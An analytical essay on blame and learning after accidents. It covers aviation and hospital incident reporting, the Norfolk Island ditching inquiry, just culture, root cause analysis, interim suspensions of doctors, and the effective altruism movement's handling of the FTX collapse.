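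Fear can also increase reporting when silence is a crime. Japanese doctors must tell the police about any "unnatural death". *Doctor as criminal* found that their reports to the police and prosecutions of health workers rose significantly between 1998 and 2008. Doctors may have reported more because they feared prosecution for staying silent, although wide press coverage had also made the rule better known. But a doctor who reports a death to avoid prosecution has little reason to explain frankly what went wrong, and the police, who receive the report, do not redesign wards. The Danish law is better for learning because it protects people who report as well as penalizing silence.

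More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. The Danish regulator noticed many cases in which aircraft had entered a runway without permission, and ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. According to Christensen, there were 23 such cases in private flying in 2002, then 52, 31, 18 and nine in the next four years. The early rise may mean the campaign made pilots more likely to report. The later fall is more encouraging because reports of all kinds did not collapse, averaging about 3,700 a year. Most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator might never have learned this from the few cases that ended in an accident.

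### Norfolk Island

On the night of 18 November 2009, an air ambulance jet from Samoa reached Norfolk Island, a remote Australian territory in the Pacific, which was under low cloud. After four failed approaches, the crew had too little fuel to reach another airport and ditched in the sea. All six people on board survived, two with serious injuries. Rescuers reached them 85 minutes later, after a firefighter happened to see the captain's torch.

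While the ATSB investigated, the regulator, CASA, took legal action against the captain. CASA had also written the rules and guidance he was flying under, so it had a stake in both who was blamed and what was fixed.

The ATSB soon suspected that pilots lacked clear guidance on when to divert if the weather at their destination worsened during the flight. It asked 50 trainee airline pilots what they would do, interviewed other pilots and read several operators' manuals, and found no consistent practice. It provisionally rated this as a critical safety issue, its highest rank, and told CASA. *The ATSB's accident investigation processes*, a chapter from a later Australian Senate inquiry, describes what happened next.

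CASA's officers responded well when they met the ATSB in February 2010. But people inside CASA raised concerns that a critical rating might affect CASA's legal action against the captain. If the guidance was unclear, CASA would find it harder to argue that he had broken a clear rule. CASA then told the ATSB in writing that the existing rules and training were sufficient.

CASA did not mention that it had asked six of its own flying inspectors what they would have done. The inspectors split evenly on whether the law required a pilot to divert, while CASA stated in its draft case for the tribunal that the law did. One senior officer worried that CASA would "look a bit foolish" if this came out in court.

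The ATSB's report, published in August 2012, rated the lack of guidance as a minor safety issue. Its chief commissioner said that the initial rating had been a cautious early judgement, and that reviewers had become less convinced of the danger at each stage. In rating a safety issue, the bureau considered the worst "credible" accident and assumed that existing safeguards, such as the operator's procedures, were working. This is a poor assumption when the safeguards themselves are suspected of being weak. The senators calculated that even if all six people had died, the consequences would have been rated "moderate" on the bureau's scale.

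In May 2013, the Senate committee issued a report that Australian Aviation's *Senate committee hands down poor verdict on performance of safety regulator* (2013) called a "near-unprecedented attack" on the two agencies. The committee found that CASA had withheld the Chambers Report, an internal review showing that CASA already knew of serious deficiencies in its oversight of Pel-Air, the jet's operator. Under an agreement between the agencies, CASA was supposed to tell the ATSB about any information that could help an investigation. According to the Australian Senate's *Communication between CASA and the ATSB*, CASA defended itself by calling the review "an internal document". The ATSB said the review was unlikely to have changed its investigation much. The senators doubted this, and referred the matter to the federal police because hindering an investigation can be a crime.

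The committee could not establish whether the two agencies had colluded over the downgrade. At least one important meeting had no minutes, and nobody had recorded the reasons for the new rating. The ATSB's own method could explain the downgrade without any pressure from CASA. This evidence is too weak to accuse anyone of changing the rating to protect a legal case, but it is easily strong enough to justify keeping minutes of such meetings, as the committee recommended, because doing so takes little effort. ABC News reported that the inquiry itself found many people in the industry reluctant to speak for fear of retribution, especially from CASA.

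The ATSB asked its Canadian counterpart to review its work, and reopened the investigation in December 2014. The Canadian reviewers found that the ATSB's methods met international standards but had been applied badly in this case. According to the ATSB's *Media statement* (2017), a new team recovered data from the flight recorders, held more than 30 further interviews and identified 36 safety factors, including 16 safety issues.

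The second report, the ATSB's *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching involving Israel Aircraft Industries Westwind*, came out in November 2017, eight years after the accident. It did not clear the captain, who had left with about 7,200 pounds of fuel when the operator's pilots normally took 8,700 on such flights, and who had miscalculated how much he needed. But the operator had no explicit fuel rules for flights to remote islands and no formal training in planning them. CASA had published little guidance on managing fuel in flight, and its auditing of operators had weaknesses.

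CASA could have pursued the captain for poor planning while admitting that its guidance needed work, since both criticisms were sound. The operator quickly stopped flying that type of jet, worked with CASA on a special audit and improved its fuel planning. But CASA did not require until 2014 that air ambulances carry enough fuel to divert from remote islands. By late 2017 it still had not moved them out of a category with weaker rules than those for other passenger flights.

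### Keeping reports away from punishment

One remedy is to separate the people who collect safety reports from those who can punish the reporters. At Naviair, a controller's report goes into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. They may give managers the reporter's name only if they find gross negligence, substance abuse or a loss of competence. The Norfolk Island case shows that formal separation may not be enough. The ATSB was independent of CASA and had legal powers to demand documents, but it could not demand a review it did not know existed. An independent investigator also needs others to have a duty to volunteer what they know.

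Investigators also need to be able to promise witnesses that their statements will not be used in a prosecution. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at an air show in Shoreham, England, and killed 11 people. The police asked the High Court for material that the accident investigators held. The court released cockpit footage but not what the pilot had told the investigators. This distinction is sensible because the cameras would have recorded the flight anyway, whereas future pilots might refuse to talk if the police could obtain their statements.

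The Danish law raises a similar question about how far protection should go. SKYbrary describes immunity for any event that a person reports, while Denmark's own account describes only immunity from prosecution "on basis of reports". Under the narrower rule, a prosecutor could still build a case from radar recordings and other witnesses. This keeps more evidence available for assigning blame, but a controller who suspects that a report will prompt someone to check the radar may not send it.

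Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones, because an investigator who knows who filed a report can ask that person questions. Reporters also need to hear what happened to their reports. Naviair found that staff otherwise see reporting as pointless paperwork. Its investigators respond when a report arrives and again when they finish their analysis, and they hold safety briefings for all controllers twice a year.

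Software firms have adopted a similar idea in the "blameless postmortem". At Etsy, an engineer involved in an outage explains, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. The reviewers try to understand why the action made sense at the time, rather than listing what the engineer should have done. The engineer then helps design the repair and teach colleagues how to avoid the same mistake.

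Etsy reports that its engineers are enthusiastic about the approach, but it gives no figures on whether outages became rarer. The approach also suits Etsy's business unusually well. Computers log most of what engineers do, so reviews start with good evidence, and an outage at a shopping site seldom kills anyone. A hospital has fewer records and faces much stronger demands for someone to answer for a death.

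### Where does just culture draw the line?

Few safety specialists want to protect everyone from blame. The psychologist James Reason argued that the "no-blame" approach of the 1990s failed to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things. He preferred a "just culture", in which people can safely report honest mistakes but know which conduct will still be punished. He estimated that organisations that had tried this judged only about 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

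The *Roadmap* sets out four kinds of conduct, which it takes from the safety consultant David Marx. The examples here apply them to the invented ward.

| Conduct | Example | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | The nurse reads the right label, then picks up the vial beside it | Support for the nurse; a change to the shelf |
| Negligence | The nurse does not read the label and is unaware of the danger, but should have known | Training, but no punishment |
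| Recklessness | The nurse knows that staff confuse the vials and skips the label to finish early | Discipline |
| Intentional violation | The nurse knows the drug is wrong and injects it anyway | Discipline and probably the police |

Reason also proposed a series of questions for judging individual cases. Did the person intend the harm? Had they taken drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a rule, and was the rule workable? Would a colleague with the same training and experience have made the same mistake? If the answer to this last question, known as the substitution test, is yes, the person is probably blameless. The test is fairer if the colleagues who answer it don't know the outcome, such as a patient's death.

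A nurse deciding whether to report needs to know in advance what counts as reckless, and the *Roadmap* does not make this clear. It describes recklessness both as taking a risk that would be obvious to a reasonable person and as consciously taking an unjustified risk. A tired nurse who never thought about the label could be reckless under the first definition but not the second. The *Roadmap* also acknowledges that some workplaces have rules that managers expect staff to break and enforce only after an accident. Staff there cannot tell whether they are being reckless until they know the outcome.

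The Conversation's *The NHS could go further than the airline industry on safety* argues that the exception for gross negligence discourages reporting and that institutions should remove the threat. This might bring in a few more reports, but it would also protect a nurse who was drunk on duty, and the public would probably not tolerate that for long. Gross negligence is very rare in reported incidents, according to SKYbrary, so a narrow exception should deter few people if they trust whoever applies it. Institutions could make the exception clearer by publishing anonymous examples of cases that did and did not count as gross negligence, and by letting respected colleagues help decide the difficult ones.

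### What do victims lose?

Protecting reporters can deprive victims of information. In Denmark, the public sees only an anonymised annual summary of the reports. A family whose relative died may feel that the institution is learning from the death while refusing to tell them about it, and after Hillsborough that suspicion is reasonable. Investigators should protect what people say to them, but tell the family what happened and what will change. They can explain that the nurse took the wrong vial from a badly arranged shelf without releasing the nurse's interview. This will not satisfy a family that wants to check the inquiry's reasoning, so a judge should be able to release a statement when the case for it is strong enough.

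Immunity does let some people escape punishment they deserve, which is another objection to it, but this happens less often than it seems. A nurse who silently put back the wrong vial would have gone unpunished anyway, because nobody would have known. By granting immunity, the hospital gives up a punishment it could almost never have imposed, and it learns about the shelf. After a death, the institution will usually hear of the event without a report, so it would give up punishments it could have imposed and learn less in return. This is a good reason for Denmark to exclude accidents from its promise of immunity. Under that promise, managers can still retrain unsafe controllers or take them off duty.

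People who think punishment matters for its own sake are harder to answer. *A quantitative investigation on criminalization of airline pilots* surveyed 3,000 people in two studies. In the first, pilots were less willing than the public to support prosecuting pilots in every case. Pilots know more about how such mistakes happen, but they also have a personal stake in the answer. A profession that writes its own rules on immunity will probably make them too generous, so victims and the public should have a say.

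Restorative approaches try to give victims something other than a punishment. They involve working out who was hurt (possibly including the nurse), what those people need and who should provide it. At a meeting, the nurse might explain what happened, the hospital might apologise, and the family might hear what will change and question it. Such a meeting still holds the nurse to account, because facing the family can be very hard.

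The measured results are promising but come from weak comparisons. Mersey Care, a health service trust in north-west England, adopted a restorative approach in 2016. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019) estimated that it saved the trust about £2.5 million a year, mainly in staff costs. They judged, without measuring it, that the approach accounted for half of a larger fall in costs. Some of them also worked for the trust.

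In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits or stays. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway. Still, these figures are good evidence that admitting mistakes need not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had long feared.

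## When is a low standard for repairs a mistake?

When staff can safely report their mistakes, an institution finds more things to fix, and "blame slowly, repair quickly" is good advice for most of them. But the advice depends on the repair doing some good, using few resources and harming nobody in particular. A poster on the wall may change nothing. A report that blames only "the system" may leave a dangerous surgeon at work, and removing a nurse as a precaution can hurt the nurse as badly as a punishment would.

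### What do hospitals fix after an accident?

Hospitals often choose repairs through root cause analysis, a family of methods for tracing an accident back to the conditions that made it likely. It began in industry, and according to the guide *Root Cause Analysis*, it is meant to uncover hidden problems without dwelling on individuals' mistakes. A team interviews the people involved, reads the records and asks why each event happened.

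In a version called the "five whys", the team keeps asking why until it finds an underlying cause. On the invented ward, the nurse injected the wrong drug because two vials looked alike. They looked alike because a buyer had switched brands, and the buyer saw no danger because nobody asks the wards about new packaging. This is useful to know, but the team follows a single chain of causes and never asks why a manager left one nurse alone at night. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, object even to the name, because it suggests that an accident has only one root cause.

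The recommendations are often weak. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses from a large American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. The teams proposed a total of 499 solutions in 106 of the analyses. Training made up 20 per cent of the solutions and reminders of existing policy 15 per cent, while changes to the physical environment and to computer systems made up about 5 per cent each. In one case, a sponge was left inside a patient after an operation. The team decided that the policy on counting sponges was effective, attributed the event to human error and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings.

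The hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients over those eight years, and the cases kept occurring. Kellogg and colleagues think the solutions were too weak. They may be right, but the recurrence is poor evidence for it. The hospital had about three cases a year in roughly 35,000 operations. At that rate, about one year in five would have one case or none by chance. If a repair halved the risk, about one year in five would still have three or more. The staff could easily have dropped a repair that worked or kept one that did nothing.

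Researchers therefore tend to rate recommendations by how likely they are to work, using a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A strong recommendation, such as a connector that will not fit the wrong tube, depends little on people's behaviour. Medium ones include new checklists and revised policies, and weak ones include training. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in Victoria, Australia. They judged 8 per cent strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak. Seventy-two per cent of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

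Later figures are similar. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations from three Australian states in 2022 and 2023, and rated 6 per cent of the recommendations strong and 43 per cent weak. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 4,579 recommendations from several countries and classed fewer than 7 per cent as strong, although its total includes the recommendations that Hibbert and Kellogg had already counted.

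These ratings are predictions, and a good training course may do more than a badly designed machine. But Lea and colleagues found little evidence that the investigations make care safer, whatever they recommend. None of the 11 studies they reviewed described a method for turning findings into recommendations.

### Why do institutions choose weak repairs?

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during cataract surgery. An assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the room. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double-checking. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The new protocol relied on the surgeon to get it right, just as the old arrangement had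 relied on a double check. A hospital can complete every item on its action plan and still leave the hazard in place, though one case can't show how often this happens.

Teams have practical reasons for choosing such repairs. British teams had 60 days to finish and were usually made up of local staff rather than professional investigators. They also had to go on working with the people they criticised. Jonas Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from several industries for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", those that somebody could currently remedy. That is sensible for a team with one accident and a small budget, but it hides causes that are expensive for one institution to fix but cheap for many to fix together.

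A safer cap for the blue vials might cost the manufacturer £1 million. If each of 100 hospitals expects £30,000 of harm from mix-ups and the new cap would prevent half of it, the hospitals would save £1.5 million in total. But no single hospital would pay for the cap, because each would save only £15,000. Each hospital's investigators will probably recommend a reminder instead, and nobody will notice that all hundred reports describe the same cap. This is why Peerally and colleagues want more analysis across incidents.

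Choosing a low standard can also be lazy. In a Hong Kong case from *Our first review*, a patient got the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The report did not explain what had been unclear but recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

A cheap repair can still cost more than it is worth. A half-hour briefing for 300 nurses at £20 an hour costs £3,000. If the hospital expects a hazard to cause £200,000 of harm and the briefing would prevent 1 per cent of it, the benefit is £2,000, so the briefing is a waste even if the hospital is certain the hazard is real. The larger harm is that people stop looking into the problem once the hospital has held the briefing, and anyone who asks for new cabinets will hear that the hospital has already dealt with it.

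### A new rule for every accident

A repair may be worth making on its own but not on top of a hundred others. *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), which the British health secretary commissioned, reports that 30 inquiries over 30 years had made more than 1,400 recommendations just on matters relevant to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which concerns the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester. Reviews of maternity care had added over 450 in five years. The overwhelming majority of recommendations to the health service included no figures for cost or expected effect.

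Hospitals told England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) that they were "swamped" with recommendations, according to HSSIB's *Recommendations but no action* (2024). Some recommendations contradicted others. Macrae's *Why safety recommendations don’t (always) work* (2025) lists eight problems, starting with too many recommendations and then weak evidence.

Fear of blame can lead to too many repairs as well as too few reports. Rules accumulate because adding one is safer for an official than removing one. An official who adds a check after a death seems to have responded, and the check takes only a few minutes from each of the thousands of people it affects. Removing a check earns little thanks, and the official will be in trouble if a patient later dies of something it might have caught. Hospitals told HSSIB that they hesitated to reject even irrelevant recommendations,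 for fear of seeming defensive.

An institution that assesses each repair as though there were no other rules will adopt too many. Thirty checks of five minutes each take up about a fifth of a nurse's 12-hour shift. Each may have been worthwhile when the nurse had time to spare, but a thirty-first would take time from patients. It would also probably prevent less harm than the earlier ones, because it would overlap with them and tired people skip checks.

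The 2025 review argues that this has happened in the English health service. It says clinical staff move into supervisory jobs to check that colleagues follow recommendations, and other care seems to have suffered because of the attention to safety. For instance, fewer than two-thirds of people with diabetes get the care that guidelines recommend. In acute hospitals, the number of nurse managers rose by 79 per cent in ten years, while the number of occupied bed days rose by 3 per cent. The review claims only that recommendations "potentially contributed" to the growth in staffing, and its figures can't support a stronger claim because hospitals had other reasons to hire. Newdick, in *Root causes of organisational failure*, counts around 100 NHS hospital inquiries since 1969 and is surprised by how little they and the reforms that followed have achieved on a larger scale.

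Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch used to produce hundreds of recommendations, many of which told the recipient exactly what to do. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants, and leaves the solution to the recipient. It repeats a rejected recommendation only when it has more evidence. This should lead to fewer bad rules, but it also gives reluctant recipients more room to do nothing.

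### Testing a repair before everyone adopts it

A repair should have a trial first if it is expensive, hard to reverse or a lasting burden on staff. Moving a vial doesn't need one, because the hospital can move it back. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health staff in Australia and elsewhere, suggests small tests that a team repeats and improves. Most of the staff it surveyed did not think that hospitals reliably carried out recommendations or that care got safer as a result.

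To test a repair usefully, the hospital must decide beforehand what should change and by how much. It also needs a comparison, such as wards that have not yet adopted the repair, and an event common enough to count. Deaths from mix-ups are far too rare, but the barcode scanners on 20 wards might sound 200 wrong-drug alarms a month. If the hospital separates the vials on ten wards chosen at random and the alarms there fall from 100 to 50 while the other ten wards stay at 100, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Scanner alarms are a better measure than voluntary reports, which can rise even as mistakes fall.

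The hospital should also test the repair for harm, since separate cupboards might delay an urgent injection. HSSIB notes that testing can reveal such unintended consequences before a recommendation spreads. If the danger is too serious to leave any ward unprotected for long, the hospital can introduce the repair ward by ward in random order and use the later wards as the comparison. It can also give each new rule an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping it. That would not remove the fear of dropping a rule, but whoever let it lapse could point to the evidence.

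Few investigations lead to anything like this. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out 45 to 70 per cent of the actions they plan, and say there is little incentive to follow them up. A hospital can't learn whether a repair worked if it doesn't know whether it made the repair.

### Can "the system" become a hiding place?

Investigators who look for an organisational cause tend to find one, because one is nearly always available. Whatever a nurse did, somebody could have written a stricter rule, bought a better scanner or supervised the shift more closely. In hindsight, each of these can look like an obvious omission. Some critics conclude that investigators find too many such causes, and that people who did wrong use them to escape blame. James Reason, whose model of accidents did much to encourage the search for organisational causes, wrote in 1997 that the pendulum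 "may have swung too far".

Reason worried mainly about causes that no manager could change. He and his colleagues later answered a broader version of the complaint: a worker's slip may fully account for an accident without being the best thing to fix. The ATSB adds that most of its investigations find no problem at the higher levels of an organisation, often because evidence is lacking or because nobody could practicably have fixed one. It also argues for asking what could have prevented an act or limited its effects, even when the person is highly culpable.

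Hospital investigations still focus more on people than on the organisation. Bowditch and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the contributing factors in the Australian investigations concerned people, such as staff decisions and communication within teams, and only 19 per cent concerned the organisation. In 11 per cent of the investigations every factor concerned people, even though nearly all of the reports claimed to take a systems approach. These figures make it unlikely that hospital investigators as a group are excusing individuals. The figures don't show which findings were correct, however, and a hospital that investigates itself has a motive to overlook its own management.

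A better form of the complaint draws on *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) by the British writer Dan Davies, which uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a decision follows from a policy, so that nobody seems to have made it. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can shout at the gate agent, who didn't write the rule and can't change it, but whoever wrote it never hears from the passenger. The institution can't hold anyone responsible, and the person who could repair the policy doesn't get the information needed to do so.

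A report that blames "communication" or "culture" can do the same. Everybody on the ward shares the culture, so nobody has to answer for it or change it. If the report says instead that the purchasing manager approved the new caps without asking the wards, it identifies something to fix and someone to fix it, without saying that the manager did wrong.

In a 2025 online discussion of Davies's idea, people disagreed about an airline captain who had switched off a terrain warning so that it wouldn't distract him while he deliberately broke the rules. The airline fired him. A former software reliability engineer objected that whatever had made such risks acceptable at the airline would remain after the captain left, and that an investigation without blame might have uncovered it. But the engineer agreed that relaxing accountability is pointless when someone is acting against the institution,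 as when a programmer plants a backdoor in software.

Another participant replied that investigators often don't know beforehand which kind of case they have, and that assuming good intentions is a poor way to find out. A pilot's interests also differ somewhat from the airline's. The participant roughly estimated that a pilot at one large American airline has about a 0.3 per cent chance of an accident over a career, so a pilot could take much more risk than the airline wants and still expect to retire safely. The participant added that people who benefit from a culture have a reason to lie to investigators who can change it, even when nobody faces punishment.

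This last argument is strong, and it limits what any promise of immunity can achieve. A captain who enjoys bullying his copilots loses something if the airline makes him stop, even if he keeps his job. Investigators therefore always need some evidence that doesn't depend on goodwill, such as recordings. Those whose job is learning also need clear rules, as Peerally and colleagues argue, on when they must refer someone to a professional regulator or the courts. A natural starting point would be recklessness, which a just culture does not excuse.

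A report can also prevent a sink by giving each organisational weakness a deadline and an owner, meaning a named post with the power to fix it. This blames nobody for the past. But if the purchasing manager gets a written warning about the caps and does nothing for a year, and another patient dies, the warning is evidence of what the manager knew and when. Knowledge is usually the hardest thing to prove against a manager, so a modest repair made on weak evidence can make it possible to assign blame fairly later.

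### When the repair is a person's removal

Sometimes the hazard is a person. A Japanese hospital has said that one surgeon was involved in several accidents within about six months of joining in 2019, in which two patients died and six were left disabled. It barred him from operating, and he resigned in 2021. Eight such outcomes are ample reason to stop a surgeon operating while others check the records, although they do not by themselves prove negligence, because the surgeon may take the hardest cases. Like the decision to move the vials, this decision is about future patients, but it could also damage the surgeon's career.

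In Britain, the Medical Act 1983 lets an interim orders tribunal suspend a doctor or restrict their work for up to 18 months without deciding whether the allegations are true. The tribunal must be satisfied that the order is necessary to protect the public, or is otherwise in the public interest or the doctor's own. It must review the order at least every six months, and only a court can extend it. A different tribunal holds the final hearing and must find the facts on the balance of probabilities, as a nurse's panel does. A 30 per cent suspicion that an anaesthetist is injecting himself with drugs from the operating theatre can therefore justify suspending him while the laboratory tests his blood, but it can't justify a finding that he did it.

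A tribunal that makes no findings still needs evidence. If it assumed that every allegation was true, the worst allegations would always lead to suspension, and anyone could get a rival suspended by inventing a serious allegation. In *General Medical Council v Hiew* (2007), the Court of Appeal told judges handling requests for more time to leave the truth of the allegations to the final hearing, but let them consider the nature of the evidence, the gravity of the allegations, the risk to patients, the reasons for the delay and the harm to the doctor.

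### What do short terms and full pay achieve?

A shorter suspension does not necessarily need less proof. Halving a suspension halves both the harm to an innocent doctor and the time that patients are protected from a dangerous one. If both effects grew in proportion to the suspension's length, the ratio between them would stay the same, and so would the amount of proof needed.

The threshold is lower for short suspensions because each month of suspension harms the doctor more than the last. A doctor on full pay loses little in the first month. Later, skills fade, patients find somebody else, and colleagues start to assume that the accusation has some basis. Suppose that keeping a dangerous doctor away from patients prevents 4 units of harm a month. Suspending an innocent doctor does 1 unit of harm in the first month, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on, or twice as much if the doctor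 is not paid. The table shows how likely the danger must be to justify each further month.

| Month of suspension | Threshold with pay | Threshold without pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 3rd | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 6th | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 12th | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 18th | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The numbers are invented, and if the danger were ten times as great, even the last figure with pay would fall to 0.31. But when the danger is moderate, a suspension that began on a reasonable suspicion can eventually need stronger proof than the final hearing does. A review is therefore useful only if the tribunal asks whether the case has become stronger since last time. The original concern will nearly always still exist, because nobody has yet investigated it.

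Continuing to pay a suspended doctor reduces the harm if the doctor is innocent and gives the employer a reason to finish quickly. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that, under the terms of a consultant anaesthetist's contract, an NHS trust could not use a tribunal's interim suspension as grounds to stop his pay. Self-employed doctors and agency nurses may have no such protection, so an order that is a mild precaution for someone who is still paid can ruin them financially.

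Announcing that a suspension "implies no finding" protects a nurse from suspicion less than a hospital might hope, because everyone knows that hospitals don't suspend people at random. The wording becomes believable if the hospital acts automatically. If every nurse involved in a fatal drug error comes off drug rounds for a week, colleagues learn nothing new about a nurse from her removal. A narrow restriction also does less damage than a broad one. The nurse can keep working without handling drugs, and an interim tribunal can require supervision instead of suspending a doctor.

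A precaution can do harm that can't be undone. According to the General Medical Council's own review, 28 doctors died by suicide or suspected suicide between 2005 and 2013 while the council was investigating them. Many already had a mental illness or an addiction, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths the investigations caused. Still, an institution should not assume a precaution is harmless just because it is meant to be temporary.

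### Where the safeguards fail

A low standard of evidence is hardest to defend when someone is removed permanently, because no later hearing will correct a mistake. A permanent ban needs the same proof as a final finding, even if a hospital calls it a precaution. A short suspension can also have a permanent effect if it covers the week of an election or the month when a temporary contract comes up for renewal.

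The "public interest" ground for suspension is also doubtful. Tribunals can use it to protect public confidence in the profession, as well as patients. If a doctor faces an accusation that has nothing to do with treating patients, suspension may not prevent any injury. It reassures people whom the accusation has led to think that the doctor did it. A decision that responds to apparent guilt is much closer to blame than to repair, and should require evidence similar to that needed for blame.

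Removing a nurse may also fail to fix the problem, because the next nurse may face the same badly arranged shelf. Removing a surgeon makes patients wait longer, which can be dangerous too. Before removing someone, an institution should be able to say what that person would probably do that a replacement would not.

Some removals need no proof of wrongdoing, because some posts exist entirely for the benefit of others. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can vote out a director of a British company without showing fault. The director has the right to put their case to the meeting first, and keeps any claim to compensation. This seems fair, since directors accept the post on those terms, and a lost vote may mean only that the shareholders wanted somebody else. A nurse who trained for years to enter a profession has a much stronger claim to stay in it than a director has to keep a post.

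Fairness is harder to judge when a position of trust has no contract, fixed term or tribunal, as with the community leaders whose judgement people questioned after FTX collapsed. Nobody can suspend such a person on full pay. Instead, people stop listening to them, often because of a rumour, and no review is ever scheduled.

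## What did the FTX collapse show about a community without an investigator?

After a plane crash or a death in hospital, an official has the job of finding out what happened. Effective altruism, a movement of donors, charities and writers who look for the most effective ways to do good, had no such official when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who co-founded FTX, was one of the movement's best-known supporters and had given large sums to its causes. He assured customers that their money was safe while he spent it on property, political donations and investments. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him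 to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

The trial settled whether Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, but not what the movement's leaders had known about his character or why some of them kept praising him.

### What did the lawyers and the regulator examine?

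Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, housed about a dozen of the movement's projects. Two trustees of the British charity also had roles in FTX's charitable work, one as chief executive of its foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser. Zachary Robinson, who ran the American charity, announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson, 2023) that EV had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX and the foundation in 2022.

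Soon after the collapse, EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, wrote that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses, and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. Three executives who had pleaded guilty later testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known. The investigation and the testimony are strong evidence against the gravest accusation, especially because the executives were cooperating with prosecutors and had little reason to protect anyone at EV.

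It is less clear what else Mintz covered. Rebecca Kagan, who sat on the American charity's board until 2023, called the investigation narrow and mainly about EV's legal exposure in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024). Rob Bensinger, a writer in the movement, first described it as purely about legal risk in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger, 2024). He then corrected himself, guessing that it had been slightly broader and might have touched on conflict-of-interest policies.

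According to Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, EV commissioned the investigation to prepare for lawsuits, to show the British charity regulator that it was acting on its own initiative, and to learn whether anyone had done something that should affect their holding an influential position. The last purpose goes beyond legal exposure, but EV published only the finding about whether anyone knew of the fraud. Robinson wrote that EV had no plans to release more, because doing so could reveal what people had said in confidence and waive legal privilege. Legal fees for the investigation and related work exceeded $750,000.

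The published finding does not settle whether anyone ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty, because someone could have heard that he deceived his business partners without learning that he took his customers' money.

The British regulator also held an inquiry and published more of its findings. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the British charity's trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse. It found no evidence that conflicts of interest over FTX's money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It still criticised the charity's procedures. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise conflicts, and the charity had not kept to its own financial policies as its income grew. The ATSB would call these safety issues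 that did not contribute. The Commission could report them without accusing anyone, but its remit covered only one charity, and most of the open questions were about the wider movement.

### The call for a postmortem

Kagan wrote in April 2024 that she had resigned over "significant disagreements" with EV's board and the movement's leaders about their actions before and after the collapse. Bensinger took their resistance to an investigation to be one of the points of disagreement. In her own, broader account, she alleged that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and tied the movement to FTX, and then shown no interest in investigations or reforms. She named nobody and called for an outside investigation that would publish its results.

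Bensinger wanted a factual account without "vague scapegoating or self-flagellation". He accepted that many people with money at stake had missed the fraud, so it was hardly surprising that the movement's members had too. But he thought they could have done more to spread word of a 2018 dispute at Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried had founded before FTX. Several colleagues had left, and one later said that concerns about business ethics were part of the reason. Bensinger did not think sharing this would necessarily have prevented the fraud, but he wanted to know what had happened to the warnings so that future ones would reach more people.

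Bensinger had seen no public argument against an inquiry, so he wrote one, as a dialogue with an imaginary opponent. The opponent says that the people who dealt most with Bankman-Fried were among his victims, and that an inquiry would hurt them again, because hindsight and hostile publicity would make small misjudgements look unforgivable. The opponent also says that people have more reason to distort the truth about FTX than about an ordinary mistake, so the movement would learn more from studying an ordinary mistake. Bensinger replied that some faults are hard to see when little is at stake. For instance, if people in the movement tend to distort the truth, they will do it most when honesty would hurt them most. He was also willing to leave out some names.

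The opponent is right about hindsight, but reviewers should still read the complaints from 2018. To limit the effect of hindsight, they should see the complaints as they looked at the time, perhaps mixed with complaints about other donors who turned out to be honest.

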